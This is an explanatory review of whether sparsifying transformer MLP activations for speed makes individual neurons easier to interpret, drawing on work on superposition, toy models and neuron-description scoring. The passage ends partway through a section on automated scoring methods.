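# Does activation sparsity added for efficiency make MLP neurons more interpretable?

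## Neurons, activation functions and the two reasons for wanting sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of hidden units in a neural network layer that output zero, or close enough to zero to ignore, on a given input. In large language models, the term usually refers to the feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which alternate with attention layers in a transformer and hold most of the model's weights. The model runs every MLP once for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If only a few hidden units matter for a token, a program can run the model faster by skipping the arithmetic for the others.

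Engineers pursue activation sparsity for that saving. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, pursue it in the hope that a rarely active unit will stand for one recognisable thing. Papers on speed often mention interpretability as a side benefit, including *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025). But most of the works that *Universal Properties* cites for the link are about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on a finished model to re-express its activations through many rarely active units. Whether a model's own hidden units become easier to interpret when engineers make them sparse for speed is a different question.

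### An MLP as a sum of neurons

A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Let x be the vector as it enters an MLP with N hidden units. An MLP neuron is one of those units together with its weights: a direction kᵢ that it reads and a direction vᵢ that it writes. The neuron takes the dot product zᵢ = kᵢ · x (its pre-activation), applies an activation function f to get its activation aᵢ = f(zᵢ), and adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. The whole layer is then a sum over neurons:

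MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N v_N

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, call the read direction the neuron's key and the write direction its value. Sparsity is attractive for both efficiency and interpretability because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons. A neuron with activation zero adds nothing to that sum, so a program can skip it, and so can a person explaining the layer's output on that token.

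The choice of f determines whether exact zeros occur. The original transformer used ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Later models moved to smooth functions, chiefly GELU and SiLU (also called Swish). *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) puts all three in one family, f(z) = z·σ(βz), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, a β of 1.7 comes close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity. Unlike ReLU, the smooth functions give nonzero outputs for negative inputs. At z = −2, SiLU gives about −0.24, which is small but still affects the output.

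Most current models also use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two read directions. The neuron takes the dot product of its input with each direction, giving g and u, then applies the activation function to g and multiplies the result by u. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several such layers, including SwiGLU (a Swish gate) and ReGLU (a ReLU gate), after cutting the number of hidden units by a third to offset the extra weight matrix. On a task of filling in missing text, held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 for plain ReLU, 1.645 for ReGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

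| Activation function | Activation of one neuron | Exact zeros? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Yes, whenever z ≤ 0 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | No |
| SiLU (Swish) | z·σ(z) | No |
| SwiGLU | g·σ(g)·u | No |
| ReGLU | max(0, g)·u | Yes, whenever g ≤ 0 |
| Top-k | max(0, z) if it is among the k largest in the layer, otherwise 0 | Yes, for all but k neurons |

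(GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU do pass through zero at isolated points, which is of no practical use.)

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, because u can have either sign. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly g·u, which equals ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]. A large positive activation therefore requires x to lie along the sum of the two read directions, while a large negative one requires it to lie along their difference. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every gated neuron as two units, one per sign. A neuron in a modern model may thus have two meanings for reasons unrelated to how often it fires.

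### How engineers obtain sparsity for speed

The amount of computation saved by skipping a neuron depends on the layer's design. In an ungated layer, reading and writing each take half the multiplications. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts 4·d·N operations per token, where d is the length of x, and 2·d·(N + k) when only k activations are non-zero. The reading half remains because the program has to compute every pre-activation to find out which are positive. In a gated layer, the program computes the gates first. When a gate is zero, the program skips the second read and the write, which together make up two-thirds of that neuron's multiplications.

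The most direct way to make activations sparse is to pretrain with ReLU gates and an L1 penalty. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) add to the usual next-token loss a term proportional to the mean absolute activation across tokens, neurons and layers. Even without this penalty, only about 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer of their 1.5-billion-parameter model are active on an average token. The mild penalty they recommend reduces the average to below 30. Luo and colleagues pretrained ReLU and SiLU versions of models between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters and found the ReLU version sparser at every size, with comparable task scores. With more training data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models denser.

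Relufication replaces the activation function of an already trained model with ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, did this to two open models, Falcon 7B and Llama 7B, then trained them on 30 billion more tokens to recover quality. Zeros rose from 1 to 94 percent of activations in Falcon and from none to 62 percent in Llama, while average zero-shot accuracy fell by between one and two points. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during that training, so the dense model's pre-activations already predicted how sparse the new one would be. This gives no sign that neurons came to respond to new properties of the text, though the distribution could also stay stable if the tokens that drive each neuron changed. *ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) increases sparsity further by adding an L1 penalty that rises in stages and then lifting the ReLU threshold slightly above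 zero. Its version of LLaMA2-7B is 89.32 percent sparse, against 66.98 percent for an earlier model that only swapped in ReLU, and its average benchmark score matches the original LLaMA2-7B's.

Top-k activation sets the number of active neurons directly by keeping roughly the layer's k largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Chong You and colleagues at Google pretrained a model this way with the recipe of Gemma 2, Google's open model family, and kept 8 percent of MLP neurons active. Exact sorting is slow during training, so they estimate a cut-off from the mean and standard deviation of the layer's values, assuming those values follow a normal distribution. They also compute the gate from only about half of the dimensions of x, which reduces the computation needed to read x. Top-k keeps the number of active neurons near k on every token, whereas an L1 penalty constrains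 only an average. Cetin and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred neurons under their strongest L1 penalty.

Thresholding needs no training. SwiGLU activations contain few exact zeros but many small values, which can be discarded. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total. They then look for the *critical sparsity*, the highest level at which the model retains at least 99 percent of its accuracy. Luo and colleagues compared rules for deciding which neurons to ignore. The best rule measures the size of each neuron's contribution to the output and sets a separate cut-off per layer, so that every layer has the same relative error. Under all these rules, researchers label neurons "inactive" even though they produced an output. Because thresholding changes no weights,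 it cannot alter what makes a neuron respond strongly in a given layer. It only removes weak responses, so any gain in interpretability would have to come from removing them.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the past tense or the presence of a character's name. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature that a person can describe. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes the idealized case of an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

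Neurons in real networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several properties that seem unrelated. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They concede that a cat's paw and a car's front might have something deep in common that people don't see, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. They also find polysemanticity especially severe in language models.

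Single neurons are worth examining, even though a feature could be any direction in the layer's space, because an MLP has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network singles out its coordinate axes. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could multiply it by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that read it, and get the same model, so there is no special reason for coordinate 17 of the residual stream to mean anything. According to *Softmax Linear Units*, a privileged basis makes it plausible that features align with neurons but does not guarantee it.

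Superposition is the leading explanation for why neurons fail to align with features. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because a strong signal on one direction leaks into its neighbours. When each feature is rare, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so there is little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the effect in small ReLU networks on synthetic data, where the nonlinearity filters out some of the interference. Polysemanticity is observed in neurons, and superposition is a proposed cause of it. If the hypothesis is right, most features have no neuron of their own, and describing individual neurons will miss them, however careful the descriptions are.

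### Few active neurons, or one meaning per neuron

Sparsity speeds up a layer of fixed width by keeping the number of active neurons per token low, and the operation count doesn't depend on which neurons are active. Suppose the same 30 neurons in a 5,632-neuron layer fired on every token and the other 5,602 were dead, meaning never active on a large sample of text. The layer would need as few operations as one in which 30 neurons fired per token but every neuron fired on some tokens. It would in effect be a dense layer of 30 neurons, each involved in processing every token. No published model looks like this, but the example shows the difference between activation sparsity and firing rate, which people tend to confuse. Activation sparsity describes how few neurons are active on a token, while firing rate is the share of tokens on which a particular neuron is active. A layer's average firing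 rate always equals the share of neurons active on the average token, but the rates of individual neurons can differ enormously.

Once few neurons are active, further sparsity also adds almost no speed. If the gate, the second read and the write count as equal parts, a gated layer with 911 of its 5,632 neurons active does about 44 percent of the dense layer's arithmetic. With 30 active it does 34 percent, and with 8 it would do 33, because it still has to compute every gate.

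Somebody who wants each neuron to mean one thing has reasons to push sparsity further and to widen the layer so that more features can have their own neuron. Korznikov and colleagues did both in a small model trained on children's stories, which they built to be interpretable. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the length of the residual vector, compared with 4 times in Shazeer's ReLU baseline. Exactly 8 neurons may fire on a token, which is 0.1 percent of the layer, against roughly 0.5 percent in the L1-trained model. Computing activations for the extra neurons takes more work, which a designer interested only in speed would avoid. Evidence from such a model applies to one made sparse for speed only if sparsity also makes neurons more interpretable at ordinary width.

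### Three questions inside one

"More interpretable" can mean that a short description of a neuron, such as "fires on words for loud sounds", better predicts when the neuron is active and when it is silent. It can also mean that neurons line up with the features the model uses. Each property that matters to the model's predictions then has a neuron that tracks it, and changing that neuron changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Finally, it can mean that a description of the active neurons accounts for the layer's whole computation, so that the activations set to zero or left undescribed contribute nothing important.

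Shabalin and Piotrowski took dense gated models that had not been trained for sparsity and kept only the strongest activations in each layer, about 50 per token. They compared the resulting neurons with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP's input-output function using many rarely active units. The neurons' very strongest activations were about as easy to describe as those of transcoder units. When the examples came from the full range of activation, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder units' scores did.

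The neurons did worse on alignment with features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the phrase. It did in about three-quarters of cases for transcoders and almost never for neurons. The test shows that specific concepts lack their own neurons, but it leaves open how much the model relies on those concepts, because such phrases may matter little to the model.

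In Gemma 3 4B, the retained neurons alone reconstructed the layer's output so badly that the error exceeded the output's variance. After the researchers trained one linear map to correct the reconstruction, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder in place, although the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. How much the discarded activations matter therefore depends on whether one measures the layer's output or the model's predictions.

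## Theory: why rare firing can align neurons with features, and why it need not

Neurons align with features when each feature is represented by a single neuron and each neuron represents a single feature. The standard theoretical argument for sparsity explains why a feature might be represented by a single neuron. Whether that neuron also represents other features depends mostly on how many neurons the layer has, how often features occur together in the text, and the network's initial weights.

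### What a limit on activations rewards

Suppose that a feature, whenever it is present, has to add a vector of length 1 to the layer's output, and that every neuron's write vector also has length 1. One neuron that writes in exactly the right direction does this with an activation of 1. If n neurons with mutually perpendicular write vectors share the work evenly, each needs an activation of 1/√n, because n · (1/√n)² = 1. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute activations, so the shared version costs n · (1/√n) = √n. A feature spread over 16 neurons is therefore four times as expensive as the same feature on one. No arrangement costs less than 1, since a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. (Several neurons that all write in the same direction can split a feature at no extra cost, so the argument is against spreading a feature over different directions and says nothing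 against duplicates.)

A top-k limit has a similar effect because it caps the number of active neurons. If k is 8, the layer can respond to eight features on a token when each feature uses one neuron, but only two when each uses four neurons of its own.

The L1 penalty can fall without activations becoming any sparser. In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's read vector by 0.01 shrinks its activation a hundredfold, and multiplying its write vector by 100 restores its contribution to the output. The penalty on that neuron falls by 99 percent, but the same neurons are active, so the model runs no faster. A spread-out feature still incurs √n times the penalty of a concentrated one, but both penalties are now so small that training barely favours either. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, counters this rescaling by penalising the enlarged write vector. Another fix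 is to hold the vectors at a fixed length. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) do this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* when they decompose language-model activations under an L1 penalty. They also argue that a meaningful measure of sparsity should not change when all the activations are rescaled.

Despite the loophole, Cetin and colleagues' L1 training left far fewer neurons active. But weight decay can itself change the degree of superposition, as it did in the 1,000-feature toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Comparisons of penalised and dense models should therefore use the same weight decay for both, so that its effects are not confused with the penalty's.

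None of this pushes a neuron to carry only one feature. If two features never occur on the same token, the L1 penalty is 1 whenever either is present, whether they have separate neurons or share one. If they usually occur together, sharing lowers the penalty. Two perpendicular features on separate neurons incur a penalty of 2, while one neuron that writes their sum incurs √2, about 1.41, and takes one top-k slot instead of two.

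*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives a related result for sparse autoencoders. Units mix features that often occur together, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping few units active. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a similar effect in small networks without an activation penalty. When a network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it represents the combination (a + b)/√2. Such mixtures may do little harm to readability, since a neuron for two things that nearly always appear together can pass for a neuron with one meaning, but mixtures of unrelated features are a problem.

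### Sharing by accident

Unrelated features can end up on one neuron even when there is plenty of room. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, and in their main example the L1 penalty helps to cause it. The toy model, which they also describe in a post called *Incidental polysemanticity*, takes in n features, passes them through m hidden neurons and has to reproduce them at the output. There are at least as many neurons as features. The same weights serve for reading and writing, the hidden neurons are linear, and a ReLU acts on the output. Each training example contains exactly one feature. If Wᵢ is the row of weights that encodes feature i, the loss is

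Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

The squared term in 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is the error on the feature itself. The inner sum is interference from other features, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

During training, the error term pushes each weight in Wᵢ up in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. As the row becomes sparser, its length gets closer to 1, the threshold rises, and larger weights fall below it until only one remains. So the penalty puts each feature on one neuron, as the √n argument predicts, and that neuron is most likely the one that had the largest weight for the feature at random initialisation.

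In a layer of m neurons, two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU clips the interference to zero, so the loss does not push the features apart. Counting all pairs of n features and allowing for the signs gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest layer and 4 in the largest. For 256 features, the expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

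A gated neuron can represent two features with opposite signs, but a plain ReLU neuron cannot, because its activation is never negative. This version of the mechanism may therefore matter more for the SwiGLU and ReGLU layers of current models than for older designs, though the toy model has no gates and so doesn't test this.

One commenter on the post suspected that the result depends heavily on the features never occurring together, and expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature switched on independently and often enough. The reply defended the assumption as fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. That seems right for rare features but doubtful for common ones, and no experiment in the exchange varied how often features coincide. The published version adds noise in the neurons as another cause. According to the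 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues establish the mechanism in stylised settings and also observe it in trained models. The survey adds that seeing a neuron respond to several features doesn't reveal why, so a list of neuron descriptions doesn't show whether the sharing is accidental or due to a shortage of neurons.

### Rare features and rarely active neurons

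The more familiar explanation for why neurons fail to align with features is that a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Two kinds of sparsity affect this differently. Feature sparsity means that a given feature is absent from most tokens, which encourages superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Activation sparsity means that most neurons are silent on a given token, and a penalty on neuron activations discourages superposition.

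Rarity encourages features to share dimensions because rare features seldom occur together. Suppose two features share one dimension, with one pointing up and the other down. This fails only when both are present. If each is present independently half of the time, that happens on a quarter of examples, but if each is present 1 percent of the time, it happens on one example in 10,000, and the network can represent an extra feature.

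*Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with networks trained to reproduce ten features through five ReLU neurons. Each feature is either absent or has a random strength between 0 and 1, and some features count more towards the loss than others. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting shown and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of examples containing a given feature | What the five neurons carry |
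|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| About 20% to 50% | Three features on neurons of their own, three more shared between two neurons |
| 15% | Two features on neurons of their own, five more shared among three neurons |
| 12% | One feature on a neuron of its own, six more shared among four neurons |
| About 5% to 8% | Eight features shared among all five neurons |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each on a pair of neurons |

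Five neurons form ten pairs, so in the last row each neuron belongs to four features. At a feature rate of 4 percent, a neuron that fires whenever any of its four features is present fires on about 15 percent of examples, while a neuron in the top row fires on at least half. Across these networks, the neurons that fire less often have more meanings, because rarer features in the data both lower the firing rate and lead each neuron to represent more features. Engineers who sparsify a language model change the layer but not the text, so the table doesn't predict the effect of their method. It does show that a low firing rate is poor evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

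That network's task is to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU only hinders it. The same researchers also trained networks that need the ReLU, in which 40 neurons compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. One absolute value takes two neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the layer could handle only 20 inputs if no neuron were shared between inputs. When each input was present in at least 30 percent of examples, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic.

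At intermediate rates, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the primary feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture of features. This resembles the drop in scores that Shabalin and Piotrowski saw in dense language models once they included weaker activations. It also suggests that thresholding could help by removing weak activations, and with them much of the mixture.

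But weak activations can carry information the model uses. Some neurons in the absolute-value networks store two features, A and B, with, for example, read weights of 2 and −½ and write weights of ½ and 2. B activates the neuron a quarter as strongly as A, but its write weight is four times as large, which compensates. Cutting off weak activations would make the neuron's description cleaner only by deleting B's signal entirely, even though the model was using it.

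Penalising activations in such toy models reduces superposition, whereas making features rarer increases it. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, adding an L1 term on the hidden layer removes superposition quite easily but raises the loss. One interpretation is that the penalty makes the model drop features whose importance is below some threshold, especially those that do not line up with neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, likewise describe how a network may ignore a feature, give it a full dimension, or make it share one, depending on how much the feature matters to the loss. A strong penalty may therefore make neurons clearer partly because the model represents fewer features. Methods that add sparsity for speed usually aim to preserve the model's quality, which limits how many features they can drop.

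### Sparse codes in which every neuron has many meanings

A layer can be extremely sparse and still be impossible to interpret one neuron at a time. Suppose we scale up the pair code at the bottom of the table to a layer of 1,024 neurons, where each feature activates a different pair. There are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs, so the layer can represent that many features. When one feature is present, only two neurons are active, so the layer is 99.8 percent sparse. But each neuron is active for 1,023 features, so seeing one neuron fire only narrows the possibilities from 523,776 to 1,023.

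The full code breaks down when several features occur together. Three features on six distinct neurons turn on all six, which form 15 pairs, three real and 12 false. Eight features on 16 distinct neurons produce 120 pairs, of which 112 are false. If a later layer can use only which neurons are on, it can't tell which pairs are real.

Using fewer of the pairs makes the code much less ambiguous. Suppose the layer uses only 10,240 pairs, chosen at random, which gives ten features per neuron and puts each neuron in about 20 features. Only about 2 percent of all pairs then represent a feature. When three features are present, the 12 false pairs produce an average of 0.23 false features, and when eight are present, the 112 false pairs produce about 2.2. This code could work for a network with few features per token, particularly if the network can also use activation strength to tell real pairs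 from false ones.

An L1 penalty discourages such codes, because the penalty on a feature split evenly over two neurons is √2 instead of 1. But with ten times as many features as neurons, the layer cannot give every feature its own neuron. It has to share neurons in some other way or drop features, which may increase the prediction loss by more than it reduces the penalty.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general upper limit on the number of concepts. If each concept has its own set of neurons, and the sets have a fixed maximum size, there can be no more concepts than there are possible sets. With 1,024 neurons and sets of one or two, the limit is 524,800 concepts. The paper notes that this count does not guarantee that individual neurons are monosemantic. In a top-k layer, a concept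 that needs more than k neurons at once can also never appear.

A neuron can fire rarely and still respond to many unrelated features. If it responds to 20 such features, each present on 0.05 percent of tokens, it fires on at most 1 percent of tokens. A neuron that responds to a single property found on 5 percent of tokens fires five times as often but is far easier to describe. A neuron's firing rate limits how many features of a given frequency it can carry, but the limit is low only for common features. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions that language models know about people who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, the average rate in the very sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, could carry a thousand features that each occur once in a million tokens without its firing rate looking unusual.

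### Why width matters

Giving every feature its own neuron takes at least as many neurons as features. Relufication, ProSparse and thresholding start from a trained model and keep its width. If that model had more features than neurons, these methods leave the shortage in place.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a network with more neurons than features. They generated 512 features, each present in one sample out of 64, so a typical sample contained eight. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover them. They scored each neuron by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above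 0.999.

Networks with two neurons for every feature reached the same loss at different learning rates, but with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

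The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's pre-activation, and a negative one keeps the neuron silent unless the input strongly matches its read direction, so weak interference from other features doesn't make it fire. The polysemantic neurons had positive biases, and most of them fired for most features. Here rare firing and single meaning go together, and the reason is visible in the weights.

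The researchers then used this to steer training by starting all biases near −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and letting weight decay raise the biases slowly until neurons began to respond. Nearly every learning rate then produced a highly monosemantic network at comparable loss. An L1 penalty on activations did about as well at its best setting. A weaker penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a stronger one hurt performance on the task.

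Even the cleanest networks kept some highly polysemantic neurons. There were 65 when the input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons computed something close to a linear copy of the input, which slightly raised the estimate of every feature. A layer can thus consist mostly of rarely active, single-purpose neurons and still contain some that are active much of the time and have no individual meaning, and the layer's average sparsity wouldn't show them.

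Varying the layer width gave the clearest support for the idea that having enough neurons for the features matters. Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. Networks steered towards monosemanticity had slightly worse loss than unsteered networks at widths of 256, 384 and 512 neurons, but slightly better loss above 512, where there were more neurons than features. Many neurons in the narrower layers also became monosemantic, but a layer of 256 neurons can give at most half of the 512 features a neuron of their own.

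In this setting, common features led to polysemantic neurons, which seems to contradict the table above, but the two kinds of network had different limits. The ten-feature networks had too few neurons, and rare features could share them with little added error. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues had enough neurons, but all the information had to pass through 64 input numbers. Once a typical sample contained about 128 features, the networks could not recover them exactly, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained. A transformer's MLP could face both limits, since it has a fixed number of neurons and reads many features from a residual stream of fixed length. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't tell from the toy results which limit applies.

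Some features cannot be captured by a single neuron, however wide the layer is. A ReLU neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary in its input space. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU unit can isolate a concept exactly only when a flat boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. Several units that must be active together can isolate a larger class of concepts, because each can exclude different non-examples. The proof concerns sparse autoencoders, but ReLU neurons in an MLP have the same kind of boundary. If a concept is surrounded by other things in the residual stream, the layer may need a group of partly ambiguous neurons to represent it.

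### Would a faster layer also be a wider one?

There is an argument that optimizing for speed should also favor interpretability. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that superposition helps when neurons are the scarce resource, but in practice the scarce resource is arithmetic. If a computer did arithmetic only for active neurons, a neuron with 20 unrelated meanings could be split into 20 dedicated neurons without extra arithmetic, because only one would be active at a time. Superposition would then offer little benefit. The paper's preliminary comparisons of how much each arrangement lowered the loss per activation also suggested that superposition is not optimal by this measure, though it becomes as good as dedicated neurons in the limit.

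They call the assumption that inactive neurons take no computation "likely too optimistic", and the operation counts of real speed methods support this. If each neuron in a gated layer were replaced with 20 dedicated ones, computing the gates alone would take about 6.7 times as much arithmetic as running the whole original layer densely, and the weights would take 20 times as much memory. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for extra width by removing connections at random, but found that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks per token, come closer to avoiding computation for inactive neurons because they skip whole blocks without checking each neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore predicts less superposition in them.

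Whether sparsity is added from the start of training or to a finished model may matter as much as the sparsity penalty itself. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that no path of equal loss connects their monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. Their negative biases worked by steering the network from the first step of training. ProSparse also raises the threshold for firing, but in a trained model whose neurons already respond to particular inputs. If language models behave like the toy networks, pretraining with an L1 penalty is more likely to align neurons with features than converting a finished model. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that pre-activations barely changed after relufication, which is consistent with this guess but doesn't test it.

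### When a neuron is silent because others were stronger

Under top-k activation, a neuron can output zero even when its pre-activation is positive. A plain ReLU neuron outputs zero only when its own pre-activation is zero or negative, regardless of the rest of the layer. Under top-k, a neuron must also be among the k strongest to fire. Zhang and colleagues call this relative activation, and they use "rank interference" for cases where stronger neurons remove an activation that would otherwise have been positive.

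With k = 2, a neuron can have a pre-activation of 3.0 on two different tokens but fire on only one. On the first token, the next strongest neurons reach 2.5 and 1.0, so the neuron fires. On the second, two other neurons reach 4.0 and 3.5, so it outputs zero. The feature it detects is equally present both times. A description such as "fires on words for loud sounds" could therefore name the right feature and still be wrong about when the neuron fires. Widening the layer without raising k can increase competition for the k active slots.

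The opposite error can also occur. On a token with only three clear features, a layer with eight slots still fills the other five if enough pre-activations are positive. Some neurons then fire on weak matches that would not have filled a slot on a token with more features. Unlike in a plain ReLU layer, how often a neuron fires also depends partly on the size of its weights relative to those of other neurons. Enlarging its read vector makes it fill a slot more often, even if its write vector shrinks to keep its effect on the output the same.

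In several speed methods, whether a neuron is set to zero depends on the other neurons in its layer. The cut-offs in You et al. and Szatkowski et al., for example, both depend on the whole layer's activations. Relufied and L1-trained models avoid this because each zero depends only on the neuron's own input, which gives plain ReLU sparsity an advantage for describing neurons one at a time.

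## How neuron interpretability is scored, and how firing rate alone can move the score

Researchers usually score a neuron's interpretability by testing whether a person or language model, given only a short description of the neuron, can tell texts on which it is active from texts on which it is inactive. Making a layer sparser changes which texts a neuron is active on, so it can raise the neuron's score even when its weights stay the same.

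### Human ratings

The simplest method is to show a person the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask whether the texts have something in common. To compare two models, researchers shuffle the neurons and hide which model each came from, so that raters can't favour one model. A high rating means the rater saw a common theme in the neuron's strongest activations. It doesn't measure whether weaker activations, which the rater never sees, fit the theme, or whether the theme also occurs in texts that don't activate the neuron. Blinding also works less well when the models differ in sparsity. Only one or two tokens per text may be highlighted for a sparse model, while most are at least faintly highlighted for a dense one, so raters may guess which model a neuron came from.

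Human work is also too slow to cover a whole model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a Transluce project, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took six hours. At that pace, separately describing the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model would take about 55,000 hours.

### Explaining and simulating

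Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed both the describing and the judging to GPT-4. GPT-4 first reads text excerpts along with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description. Then, given only the description, it predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations a:

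r = cov(s, a) / (σₛ · σₐ)

A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the true ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Each token contributes in proportion to how far its values lie from the average, so a few strong activations count for far more than many weak ones. OpenAI's post of the same title covers all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Choi and colleagues report the average score as 0.151.

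The score depends on which texts the simulator is given. Top-and-random scoring uses the texts that activate the neuron most plus randomly chosen ones, while random-only scoring leaves out the top texts. For a neuron that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, a random sample of 320 independent tokens has a 73 percent chance of containing no active token, which leaves nothing to correlate. The chance is higher in real text, because words on one topic cluster together. Random-only scoring therefore needs very large samples for rarely active neurons. Top-and-random scoring always includes strong activations, but the random texts are nearly all silent for such a neuron, so the simulator can score well just by recognising the top texts.

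A high simulation score shows that the description predicts where strong activations fall, but not that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description, or only on that. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested both properties on GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates, even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence.

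A neuron can score low because its description is poor. Choi and colleagues list five candidate descriptions of a single Llama neuron, with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The best one named word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst referred vaguely to technical information. A neuron can also score high because its description lists several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture and writes a separate description for each part. Together, these descriptions might predict the neuron's activations very well, but that would not be evidence that the neuron has one meaning.

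### Detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads the description and a set of whole texts and decides which texts activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right place. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, the marked spans are idioms such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". If "Scotland" were marked instead, the model should reject the text.

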